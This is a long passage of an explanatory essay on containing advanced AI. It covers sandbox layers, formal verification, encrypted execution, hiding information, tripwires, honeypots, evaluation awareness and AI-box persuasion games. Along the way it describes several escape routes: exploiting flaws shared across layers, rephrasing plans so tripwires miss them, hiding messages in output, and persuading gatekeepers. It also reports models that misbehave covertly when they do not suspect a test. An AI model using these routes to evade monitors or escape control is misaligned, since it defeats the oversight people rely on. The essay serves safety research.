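Detection also helps more than an extra layer. If a detector stops nine out of ten escapes in progress, the total chance of escape falls to about 1 in 990. This assumes that being able to defeat the layers doesn't also help an AI defeat the detector, but an AI that is good at finding flaws in sandboxes may well be good at finding them in detectors.

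Babcock and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in their 2016 diagram of a container. Most attacks move outward one layer at a time, but two go through the AGI's outputs and give it higher-level control without breaking the layers in between. Babcock and colleagues called these two routes more critical to defend against because they reduce the container's effective depth. A person who can switch off all three layers is also a weakness the layers share.

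The numbers in the example are made up, and there are few real ones to replace them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark. A developer therefore can't look up whether a given layer fails 1 time in 20 or 1 time in 2,000.

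### How good are models at finding flaws?

The chance of a shared weakness depends on how well an AI can find and exploit security flaws, which was still guesswork when the 2017 guidelines were written. By 2026 there was direct evidence. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working on its own, could find and exploit flaws in nearly all the software that researchers tried it on, including several major encryption libraries. Those flaws were programming errors, but according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, researchers then used the same model to find improved attacks on the mathematics of encryption methods. One of these attacks significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected.

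In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They added that the weaknesses had always existed, which means human experts had missed them.

The software immediately around AI agents also has a poor record. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 denylists, lists of commands that an agent may not run. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers tested these in a sandbox. Depending on the type of workaround, 69% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, contestants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three coding agents offered as targets: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. Rashidi also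 reports that capable frontier models could find and exploit container flaws in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark whose designers had planted flaws of known kinds.

This evidence doesn't establish the odds for a particular container. A model that searches a program for flaws at its developers' request may have the source code and plenty of time, while a contained model may have neither. But many popular sandboxing tools are open-source, so a contained model could have learned about them in training. Given how widely Mythos Preview succeeded, a 1 in 100 chance of a shared weakness looks optimistic for a container built from ordinary software that nobody has searched with a comparable model.

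Developers can use their best model to find and fix flaws in the container before they test the next model, so that the container improves along with the models. This works best under a soft takeoff, and even then a new model may find flaws that the previous one could not.

### Proving that the boundary holds

Repairs fix only known flaws, but a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including unknown ones. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) attempt such a proof for an agentic framework, the layer of software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

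Their method starts from a fixed list of the action types the framework accepts. PocketFlow, the small framework they verified, accepts four. The policy they wanted to enforce lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a set number of steps.

The proof then models the AI with almost no assumptions, as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types, with any contents, at any time. Programmers call this "havoc". It covers a superintelligence, a broken model and a random number generator equally well, because all three can return only actions from the same set. The proof therefore does not depend on the AI's training, intelligence or goals.

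The proof then compares a simple abstract model, *M*, of how a safe boundary behaves with a description, *I*, of how the framework actually operates. In both, a step starts in a state *s*, the AI emits an action *a*, the framework produces a boundary event *e*, and the state changes to *s′*. If the framework rejects the action, *e* has no effect. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that is true when the step is allowed.

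Moon and Varshney say that *I* refines *M* if three things hold:

- The starting states of *I* and *M* match.
- Whenever *I* and *M* are in matching states and *I* takes a step, *M* can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state.
- If the step in *M* satisfies the policy for *M*, the matching step in *I* satisfies the policy for *I*.

The soundness theorem is that if *M* is safe for every possible sequence of actions, and *I* refines *M*, then *I* is also safe for every sequence. The proof starts with any sequence of actions the AI might choose. The two descriptions start in matching states, and each step of *I* has a matching step of *M*, so the whole run of *I* has a matching run of *M* with the same actions. Every step of that run of *M* is safe, because *M* is safe for all sequences. By the last condition, every step of *I* is safe too.

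The argument is valid, and general results about undecidability do not rule it out, because Moon and Varshney have to check one simple program, not every possible program. Most of the work is in writing the two descriptions and showing that they match. Moon and Varshney gave this task to language models, which wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs automatically. In four runs on two small workflows, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

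An automatically written specification may be correct and still protect nothing. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney hid the framework's code from the step that wrote the safety property, so that the property could not just redescribe the code. They also planted errors in the proofs and confirmed that Dafny rejected the altered proofs. In one comparison, they let the same step see the code for a workflow that didn't fit their template. The model left a field of the template empty, and the safety rule about that field became true because it had nothing to apply to. The specification still passed every check, and Moon and Varshney say that a further check is needed.

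The larger condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. The proof does not establish this. It does not cover bugs in the Python software that runs the framework, in the operating system, in the sandbox or in the hardware, and it does not cover timing effects or other covert channels. It also excludes the code that converts the model's raw output into a typed action, which is among the first software that the output reaches. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had existed for nearly a decade, and they recommend using an ordinary sandbox underneath the verified layer.

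The theorem shows that an agent can take only permitted actions through its tool interface, assuming it has no other way to act outside the sandbox. Much of the work on sandboxing is about blocking those other ways. The result is still useful because agents normally act through the interface, and a list of approved tools that a framework provably enforces is far better than a fragile denylist.

How much Moon and Varshney's proof guarantees depends on how tightly the framework restricts an agent's actions. If the agent can run any command, the proof shows only that its commands go through the framework. Coding agents usually need almost that much freedom. The method also cannot judge the content of an action, so an agent could give a dishonest or dangerous answer without breaking any rule the proof can express.

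### Running an AI under encryption

Homomorphic encryption would remove much of the need to trust the barriers around the program. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Whoever holds the key can then decrypt the result, which matches what the same calculation would give on the original numbers. The 2017 guidelines count this kind of encrypted computation as heavy containment. The idea of using it to contain an AI goes back to a post by the researcher Paul Christiano.

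The developers would encrypt the AI and its inputs, and a host computer would run the AI without the key. If the host behaved differently depending on what the AI was thinking, anyone watching the host could tell two encrypted values apart without the key, which the encryption is supposed to make infeasible. So the AI should have no way to deliberately control the host, even if the host's software is full of flaws, though it might trigger a flaw by accident.

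This would be a much stronger barrier than a sandbox, but it would require far more computation. Encrypted numbers are far larger than ordinary ones, and when a choice in the program depends on an encrypted value, the host has to compute both sides because it can't read the value. Babcock and colleagues give no figure for the slowdown. With a thousandfold slowdown, which would historically have been a good result for a large computation, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours, and a month of training would take more than eighty years.

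Encryption would also prevent developers from seeing what the AI is doing. Logs, debuggers and tripwires that read the AI's plans are useless on encrypted data unless someone decrypts it on another machine, which gives up some of the protection. Operators would still have to decrypt and read the AI's answer.

The security of the method rests on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The most important is learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of numbers **s** and publishes many equations of the form

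*b* = **a** · **s** + *e* (mod *q*)

where **a** is a random list of numbers, *e* is a small random error, and "mod *q*" means that only the remainder after division by *q* counts. Without the errors, anyone could find **s** with school algebra. With them, the problem appears to be very hard. To encrypt a single bit, the sender adds either 0 or about *q*/2 to *b*. Someone who knows **s** can subtract **a** · **s** and see whether the remainder is closer to 0 or to *q*/2. Adding two encrypted bits adds the messages, which is what makes the scheme homomorphic, but it adds the errors too. After enough operations the error would swamp the message, so the host has to keep carrying out an expensive procedure to reduce it.

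Most practical schemes save time and space by using structured versions of the problem. In Ring-LWE, a single list of *n* numbers replaces a table of them, and *n* is called the degree. Module-LWE combines *k* such blocks, and *k* is called the rank. Ring-LWE is the case where *k* is 1.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on problems of exactly this structured kind, which an AI had discovered. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had studied the findings in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out less important factors, as

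*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. The attack needs a large quantum computer. It does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to withstand such computers. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard, while older attacks would need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach.

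CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, and its reassurance about the standards does not automatically apply there. The attack's advantage grows with the degree. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank to increase security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the degrees in standardised schemes are much too small for the attack to matter. Common homomorphic schemes, however, use a rank of 1 and degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands.

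The computer scientist Scott Aaronson initially concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he noted that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. The growth doesn't protect a scheme with a rank of 1, so in theory homomorphic encryption looks more exposed than the standards.

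Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's deployed systems. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. CIRG's assessment agrees on the main points. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack against unstructured lattices. CIRG counts some of Anthropic's other results as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Developers could build an encrypted container on unstructured lattices, but it would be less efficient, and inefficiency is already the main obstacle.

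Breaking the encryption would not automatically free the AI. A contained AI has no quantum computer and sees only its own thoughts, not the encrypted numbers on the host. Outsiders with a copy of the encrypted data would gain most directly, because they could decrypt the AI and run it themselves. But the developers would lose their guarantee that the AI cannot steer the host. That guarantee depends on nobody finding a fast way to solve certain lattice problems, and an AI recently found a faster way to solve some of them.

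## Can the system be kept from knowing about the outside world and the traps set for it?

Besides using barriers to limit what a system can do, Babcock and colleagues wanted to limit what it knows, because an AGI planning an escape needs to know what stands in its way. Security engineers usually distrust this kind of protection, which they call "security through obscurity", because secrets about a widely used product tend to come out. A burglar, for example, can buy the same model of lock and take it apart at home. Babcock and colleagues argue that containment is different because researchers control all the information a contained system learns from.

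### What the developers would have to hide

The guidelines' list of sensitive material starts with personal information about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation, salesmanship and cybersecurity, and manuals for the software and hardware the AGI runs on. A slightly more sophisticated AGI could also learn psychology from novels, or about its surroundings from texts on computing, engineering and physics. One that can do experiments might not need to read anything, because it could work out its environment "the hard way, as humanity has". This material covers most of what anyone would want a general system to know, and Babcock and colleagues leave it to later researchers to decide what to withhold.

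Babcock and colleagues suggest measures for each of their three grades of containment. Under light containment, researchers avoid supplying sensitive material, perhaps using a content filter to catch anything they missed in a large dataset. Under medium containment, the system interacts only with a virtual environment or a narrow, well-defined domain that has few clues about anything else, such as the Atari games that DeepMind had trained a program to play. Heavy containment would run all of the AGI's computation inside a virtual world and require a proof that even a complete description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. They doubt that anyone can produce such a proof.

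Hiding information also conflicts with value learning, one of the two properties that are supposed to eventually make containment unnecessary. To learn what people value, a system needs data about what they say they want and what they choose. Suppose the data show that a man turned down a promotion to look after his sick mother. This is good evidence of what he values, but a manipulative system could also use it to work out what to promise him. Babcock and colleagues hope that some subset of the data will be enough for value learning but too little for manipulation. They expect, though, that value learning will weaken the protection that hiding information provides, and that other measures will have to compensate. The protection would be weaker while the system is still learning human values, when its developers can't yet trust it to act on them.

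### How much can a mind infer from very little?

Hiding a fact is pointless if the system can work it out from what it already has. Babcock and colleagues report a disagreement about how likely this is. Yudkowsky had speculated that a superintelligence would learn much about how the world works from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI startup Vicarious, had argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation.

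Yudkowsky made his case in a 2008 short story, "That Alien Message", in which people on Earth stand for an AI and the beings who send them messages stand for its developers. The average person on Earth has what we would call an IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one change per second, and the flickers encode a picture. The first picture contains about half a megabyte and takes about seven weeks to arrive. Another follows every ten years. Scientists work out from the first few that the senders live in a universe with different physics, and later generations work out the senders' psychology. The senders are slow and not very bright, and people on Earth eventually persuade them to grant access to their network. Studying and persuading the senders takes about thirty minutes of the senders' time. Within three of the senders' days, or half a billion years on Earth, people on Earth have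 built their own machines in the senders' world.

The story's best-known claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. A later essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, sets out to investigate this. There is little direct evidence for the claim. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, somebody cited as support a program that had found physical laws in measurements. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's rejected it as mostly a "rigged demo", partly because the program's makers had told it what kind of law to look for.

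Information theory limits how much a system can learn from data, but the limit is high. A message of *n* bits can single out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, so half a megabyte is enough to choose among more theories than anyone could ever write down. A more useful limit for containment is that a system, however intelligent, can't learn about a fact from data that are uncorrelated with it. For example, it may be able to infer the law of gravity from a video of a falling apple, but almost certainly not the operator's password.

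The story's scientists also start with mathematics, physics and a lifetime's experience of persuading other people. The story therefore shows what long thought can add to a large stock of knowledge, while George's point is about how a mind acquires that knowledge in the first place. Both could be right, in which case hiding information would work much better on a system that starts with no knowledge than on one that already has a lot.

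Even a system that starts with no information about the outside world can learn about it from the questions it receives. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gives the example of chemists who ask an oracle for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. Their question reveals that there are living things made of proteins, that the chemists can read a protein's structure, and that they can't solve the problem themselves. One measure of the information in a message is the length of the shortest program that would print it. No general method can calculate this length, but a superintelligence would estimate it better than its developers could. Armstrong concludes that developers cannot know how much they reveal, and ranks restricting an oracle's input below the other ways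 of limiting what it knows.

### Simulated worlds

Resetting the oracle after every run ranks above it, as does adding "fake levels of reality", which means running virtual machines inside other virtual machines. A program that breaks out of the innermost machine ends up in another one and can't easily tell whether it has reached the real computer. Armstrong thinks this is useful for a highly technical oracle that gets highly technical questions, presumably because such a system knows little about what the real world should look like.

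Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, studied how simple a simulated world can be if the agent inside must not notice the simplification. An agent has no direct access to the world. It takes actions and receives outcomes, so a simulation only has to reproduce what Rosas and colleagues call the interface, which is the probability of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions:

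p(*y*₀, …, *y*ₜ | *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ)

Here *a* stands for the actions and *y* for the outcomes up to time *t*. If two worlds have exactly the same interface, no agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart from its inputs and outputs.

Their example is a robot with a deck of thirteen cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and its camera registers only whether the top card is red or black. A full simulation would have to track which of the 13! (about 6.2 billion) possible orders the deck is in. But the robot never sees a number or a suit, so the simulation can make up colours as it goes along. If the deck has six red cards and seven black ones, and two reds and a black have appeared since the last shuffle, the next card should be red with probability 4/10.

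Rosas and colleagues put the size of this reduced model at roughly 13², or 169, states, because it tracks only how many cards of each colour have been seen since the last shuffle. That is enough for one pass through the deck. After thirteen moves without a shuffle, the colours repeat in the same order, and a robot with a good memory would notice if they didn't. A model that stores the order of the colours needs up to about 16,000 states, still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion.

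The small model records only colours, so operators can't use it to find out whether the robot has brought the queen of hearts to the top. Some worlds can be compressed further if the model's internal probabilities are allowed to be negative. The final predictions are still correct, but a probability of minus 20% has no meaning, and operators can't follow a run through the model step by step. Operators may also want to run a model backwards to find out what led to a disaster, which usually requires yet another model. This is impossible in the card example because the shuffling breaks the mathematical conditions for reversing the robot's world. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model can have all the desirable properties.

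The result applies only to exact copies of an interface. Such a copy is realistic for a card-playing robot, but for a system that converses with people, it would have to reproduce the probabilities of everything a person might say in reply, which nobody can write down. The result also covers only what passes through the interface. A system could get other clues by detecting something about the computer it runs on, so the heavy version in the 2017 guidelines also puts the system's own computation inside the virtual world.

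A deeper difficulty is that a simulation has to resemble the real world for developers to predict how a system will behave after release, but a good resemblance also teaches the system about the real world. A system tested in an Atari game would learn almost nothing about people from it, but developers would learn very little from its behaviour there about how it would treat people.

### Tripwires and honeypots

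Developers also have to hide their tripwires, the alarms they set for the AGI. Babcock and colleagues divide these into two kinds. *Semantic* tripwires respond to the content of the AGI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. *Technical* tripwires respond to how the program runs, such as when the AGI has modified itself or code is executing somewhere it shouldn't. Building a semantic tripwire takes detailed knowledge of the AGI's algorithms, most of which did not exist in 2017, so the guidelines recommend working on technical ones first.

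Babcock and colleagues compare a semantic tripwire to an *assert* statement, a line in a program that checks a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. Unlike an ordinary program, an AGI might study these checks. If it knew that a tripwire searched its plans for certain ideas, it could look for a way to represent the same plan in a form the search would miss. Babcock and colleagues therefore want to put tripwires outside the memory the AGI can read.

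They also worry that developers will switch off an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. This is likely because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 includes a real escape attempt, and a tripwire goes off by mistake in 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, the developers would investigate about 100 false alarms and at most one real one.

A honeypot is a tripwire with bait. Developers leave something valuable, such as extra computing resources or the answer the system is looking for, where the system is forbidden to go, and wait to see whether it breaks the rule. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that honeypots are important while developers are first testing a system for betrayal, but nearly useless once it becomes superintelligent. The paper compares them to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which was a worthwhile test only because Adam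 and Eve were not very clever. If they had been smarter than God, they would have avoided such an obvious trap.

This argument is convincing about testing. A system that recognises the bait will leave it alone whether or not it is trustworthy, so the developers learn nothing from its restraint. But the honeypot may still work as a deterrent, because a system that can't tell a real opening from a fake one has a reason to leave both alone. The paper notes that the risk of getting caught would push an oracle towards better behaviour, and it recommends random checks. Developers ask questions they could answer themselves, given time, and wait until the oracle has answered before choosing at random which answers to verify, so the oracle can't predict the choice, however intelligent it is.

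Developers still use honeypots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### A tripwire the AI wants to trigger

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a tripwire that developers don't have to hide from the AI. They would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, and the secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't get itself shut down. The idea builds on earlier work on shutdown-seeking AI, including a paper by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

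The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with an off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can get out of it and press the switch. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access can set up a public website that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. Developers worried about manipulation can add puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating the operators. A dangerous AI switches itself off, while one too weak to reach the switch soon gives up and gets on with its work.

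Conitzer also sketches a proof. Describe an AI by a list of numbers, one for each ability. Then assume that for every dangerous list **c** there is a list **a**, lower on every ability, such that:

- any AI with at least the abilities in **a** can break out of the inner sandbox;
- developers will test an AI whose abilities **b** lie between **a** and **c** before they try anything stronger;
- that AI will immediately break out and press the switch;
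- the developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody ever builds an AI with the abilities in **c**, because they would first have to test one with the abilities in **b**, and that test would make them stop. The proof is valid, but Conitzer offers it mainly to show how heavily the proposal relies on its assumptions.

The second assumption rules out a hard takeoff. The fourth is about the developers, who Conitzer worries would respond to repeatedly losing a useful AI by just strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The third seems the hardest to secure, because it requires training to have given the AI the intended goal. If training has gone wrong and the AI wants to survive, it can stay in the inner sandbox and do its work without pressing the switch, and the developers won't be able to tell it from an AI too weak to get out. An ordinary tripwire at least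 doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. Conitzer recommends the valve only as an addition to other safety measures, where it could still catch an AI that has the right goal but is more capable than anyone expected.

### Models that have already read the list

The guidelines' list of things to withhold consisted mostly of psychology, negotiation, cybersecurity, software manuals, novels and physics. Developers still control what their systems learn from, as Babcock and colleagues said, but they now train language models on nearly everything on that list. The training data include much of the public internet, where anyone can read the containment literature and Yudkowsky's story.

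They can still hide details of a particular run, such as which monitors are active, what triggers them, and whether the customer in the conversation is real. A model has to infer these details from what it sees, and researchers have begun to measure how well models can do this.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models each answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

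The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work in an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

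These numbers measure what models can do when asked directly, which is probably more than they do unprompted. They also depend on how researchers choose the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts was due to which model had written them, when none of it should have been. They developed a correction for this, but the scores above do not include it. Evaluators can also make tests harder to spot. Coding tests that closely imitate real sessions have brought several frontier models down to near chance at telling the two apart.

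Another approach is to count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. The results vary widely. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rising to 20.6% in later experimental models. But Li and colleagues cite a set of tests for scheming in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significant rise for Claude Sonnet 5.

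A fall in these remarks does not necessarily mean that models suspect tests less often, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their suspicions. In April 2026, Anthropic published measurements of Claude Mythos Preview based on the model's internal activity as well as its words. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only internally, 0.8% only in words and 0.3% in both, while another 9.4% were unclear. Someone reading only the model's words would therefore have missed the awareness in about six out of seven turns that clearly showed it. Reading a model's internal activity this way comes close to the semantic tripwire that Babcock and colleagues thought was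 out of reach in 2017.

Models also behave differently when they suspect a test. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the passages where a model reasoned about being tested, and its covert misbehaviour increased. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them, it decreased. Neither change accounted for all of the misbehaviour, possibly because deleting the words leaves some of the awareness in place. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

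A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is easier to contain but harder to study, and the container was built for studying it. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research has already met this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, giving the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment.

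## Can the people guarding the system be persuaded to release it?

Developers learn about a contained system by reading what it writes, which gives the system a chance to influence at least one person. Vinge and Chalmers both expected a superintelligence to escape this way. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a two-person game played in a chat window.

### The AI-box experiment

One person plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They talk by text for at least two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. The gatekeeper may decide in advance to refuse, and the AI player pays a small sum if the gatekeeper doesn't give in. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

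He wrote detailed rules only after the second game, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both. The AI player can promise or threaten anything within the story but can't offer a real bribe. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting a smaller concession, even one that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may argue illogically, drop out of character or just say no. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to have supplied one, and both players have to treat it as real.

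Neither player may reveal what happened in the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that sceptics who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. He is probably right, since an AI player can choose arguments to suit a particular opponent. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether whatever made the gatekeeper give in would work on a real operator or only in a game.

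Yudkowsky later played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, saying he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. The often-quoted figure of three releases in five attempts combines these games with the two earlier ones.

### Later games

Other people have played since. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, reports that Justin Corwin ran 26 games and won many but not all of them. Corwin set no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him.

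In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after an earlier loss. Tuxedage is a user of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, no longer stood by the decision after some thought, but said it had been more than a momentary lapse.

Tuxedage then played the AI twice more, charging $300 to play and $750 if the AI won. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage lost both games, one after two and a half hours and the other after five. Beforehand, Tuxedage had put the AI's chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers had put them at 2% and less than 1%. Both gatekeepers were still impressed, and thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage wondered whether they were just justifying the money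 they had spent.

Tuxedage gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, though it isn't clear whether this includes the win as gatekeeper. In single games by other players, the gatekeeper released the AI in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* and held out in *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*. Tuxedage tells gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception is "a statistical anomaly".

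### What the games can show

Three releases in five games is very little data. Even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. Players also choose whether to write up a game, and a surprising release is more interesting to write about than two hours of refusal.

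The low stakes matter more than the sample size. Two of Yudkowsky's wins were for $10 and $20. The gatekeeper in his third win later said that he tried to be indifferent to the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. A real gatekeeper would have a much stronger reason to refuse, because releasing the system could be a catastrophe, but might also have a stronger reason to agree, because a real AI could offer a cure that works.

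The usual reply to these objections is that a single success is enough, because Yudkowsky was answering people who said that no words could ever change their minds. If a person with ordinary human ability can persuade one of them, a text-only channel isn't safe just because the gatekeeper is determined, and a superintelligence should be more persuasive than Yudkowsky was. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* uses his results to make this argument.

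This reply counters the claim that a determined gatekeeper can never fail. It is weaker as evidence about real containers, because a gatekeeper who gives in when nothing is at stake may refuse when the danger is real. It also doesn't show how often gatekeepers would fail. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The rules also make the game unlike any sensible container. A single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI and can't consult anyone, which makes the AI's task easier. But the AI can't win by deceiving the gatekeeper about what an action will do, or by approaching someone else, such as a night janitor. Those routes might be easier for a real system than winning the argument.

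### Human factors in the 2017 guidelines

Babcock and colleagues cover several routes that the game leaves out, some of which don't require the AI to persuade anyone. Staff working with an AGI would know the stakes were very high, and the stress would make mistakes more likely. An employee might release the system for ideological reasons. A laboratory with a working prototype would probably attract spies, whose efforts could weaken the container from outside.

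Besides talking to its operators, the AI might hide messages in its ordinary output or in physical side effects of its computation. These messages could reach people outside the project or staff with no training in containment. Someone who doesn't understand the system might then release it by doing something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a device.

Babcock and colleagues also explain why the problem may be easier than ordinary security. A large company has to guard against mistakes by thousands of employees, but only a few people need to interact directly with an AGI, so the developers can screen and train them carefully. These people could still face "extremely clever trickery". The guidelines cite Yudkowsky's games as evidence of how an AI might argue for its release, but note that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or the ways an AI might get people to open a container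 by accident.

The argument about small numbers applies best to a system that its developers haven't yet released. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to released chatbots every week, and nobody has screened them. The argument also holds only if the developers limit who can affect the container, as well as who can use the terminal. For example, a cleaner who never speaks to the AI but can reach its cables needs some training.

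### How persuasive are language models?

In Yudkowsky's game, a person plays the AI, but researchers can now test directly how persuasive AI systems are. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

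The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points compared with a control group, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. For one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This suggests that hiding researchers' personal information, as the guidelines recommend, would only slightly reduce a model's persuasive power, at least over political opinions.

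*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two studies, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average.

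The models were also better at persuading people to give up a small amount of money. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence.

Participants in the study were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), so a gatekeeper can't rely on feeling deceived as a warning. But when the researchers limited the models to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, the models lost their advantage and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models were still very persuasive under those limits, since the coached debaters moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

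### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

None of these experiments tested whether a model can persuade a trained operator to release it. If an operator rated the statement "we should release this system" at 5 out of 100, a 16-point shift would raise the rating to only 21, and the operator would still be firmly against release. The participants were also paid members of the public who had not been told to resist, had no colleagues to answer to and would not lose a job by changing their minds.

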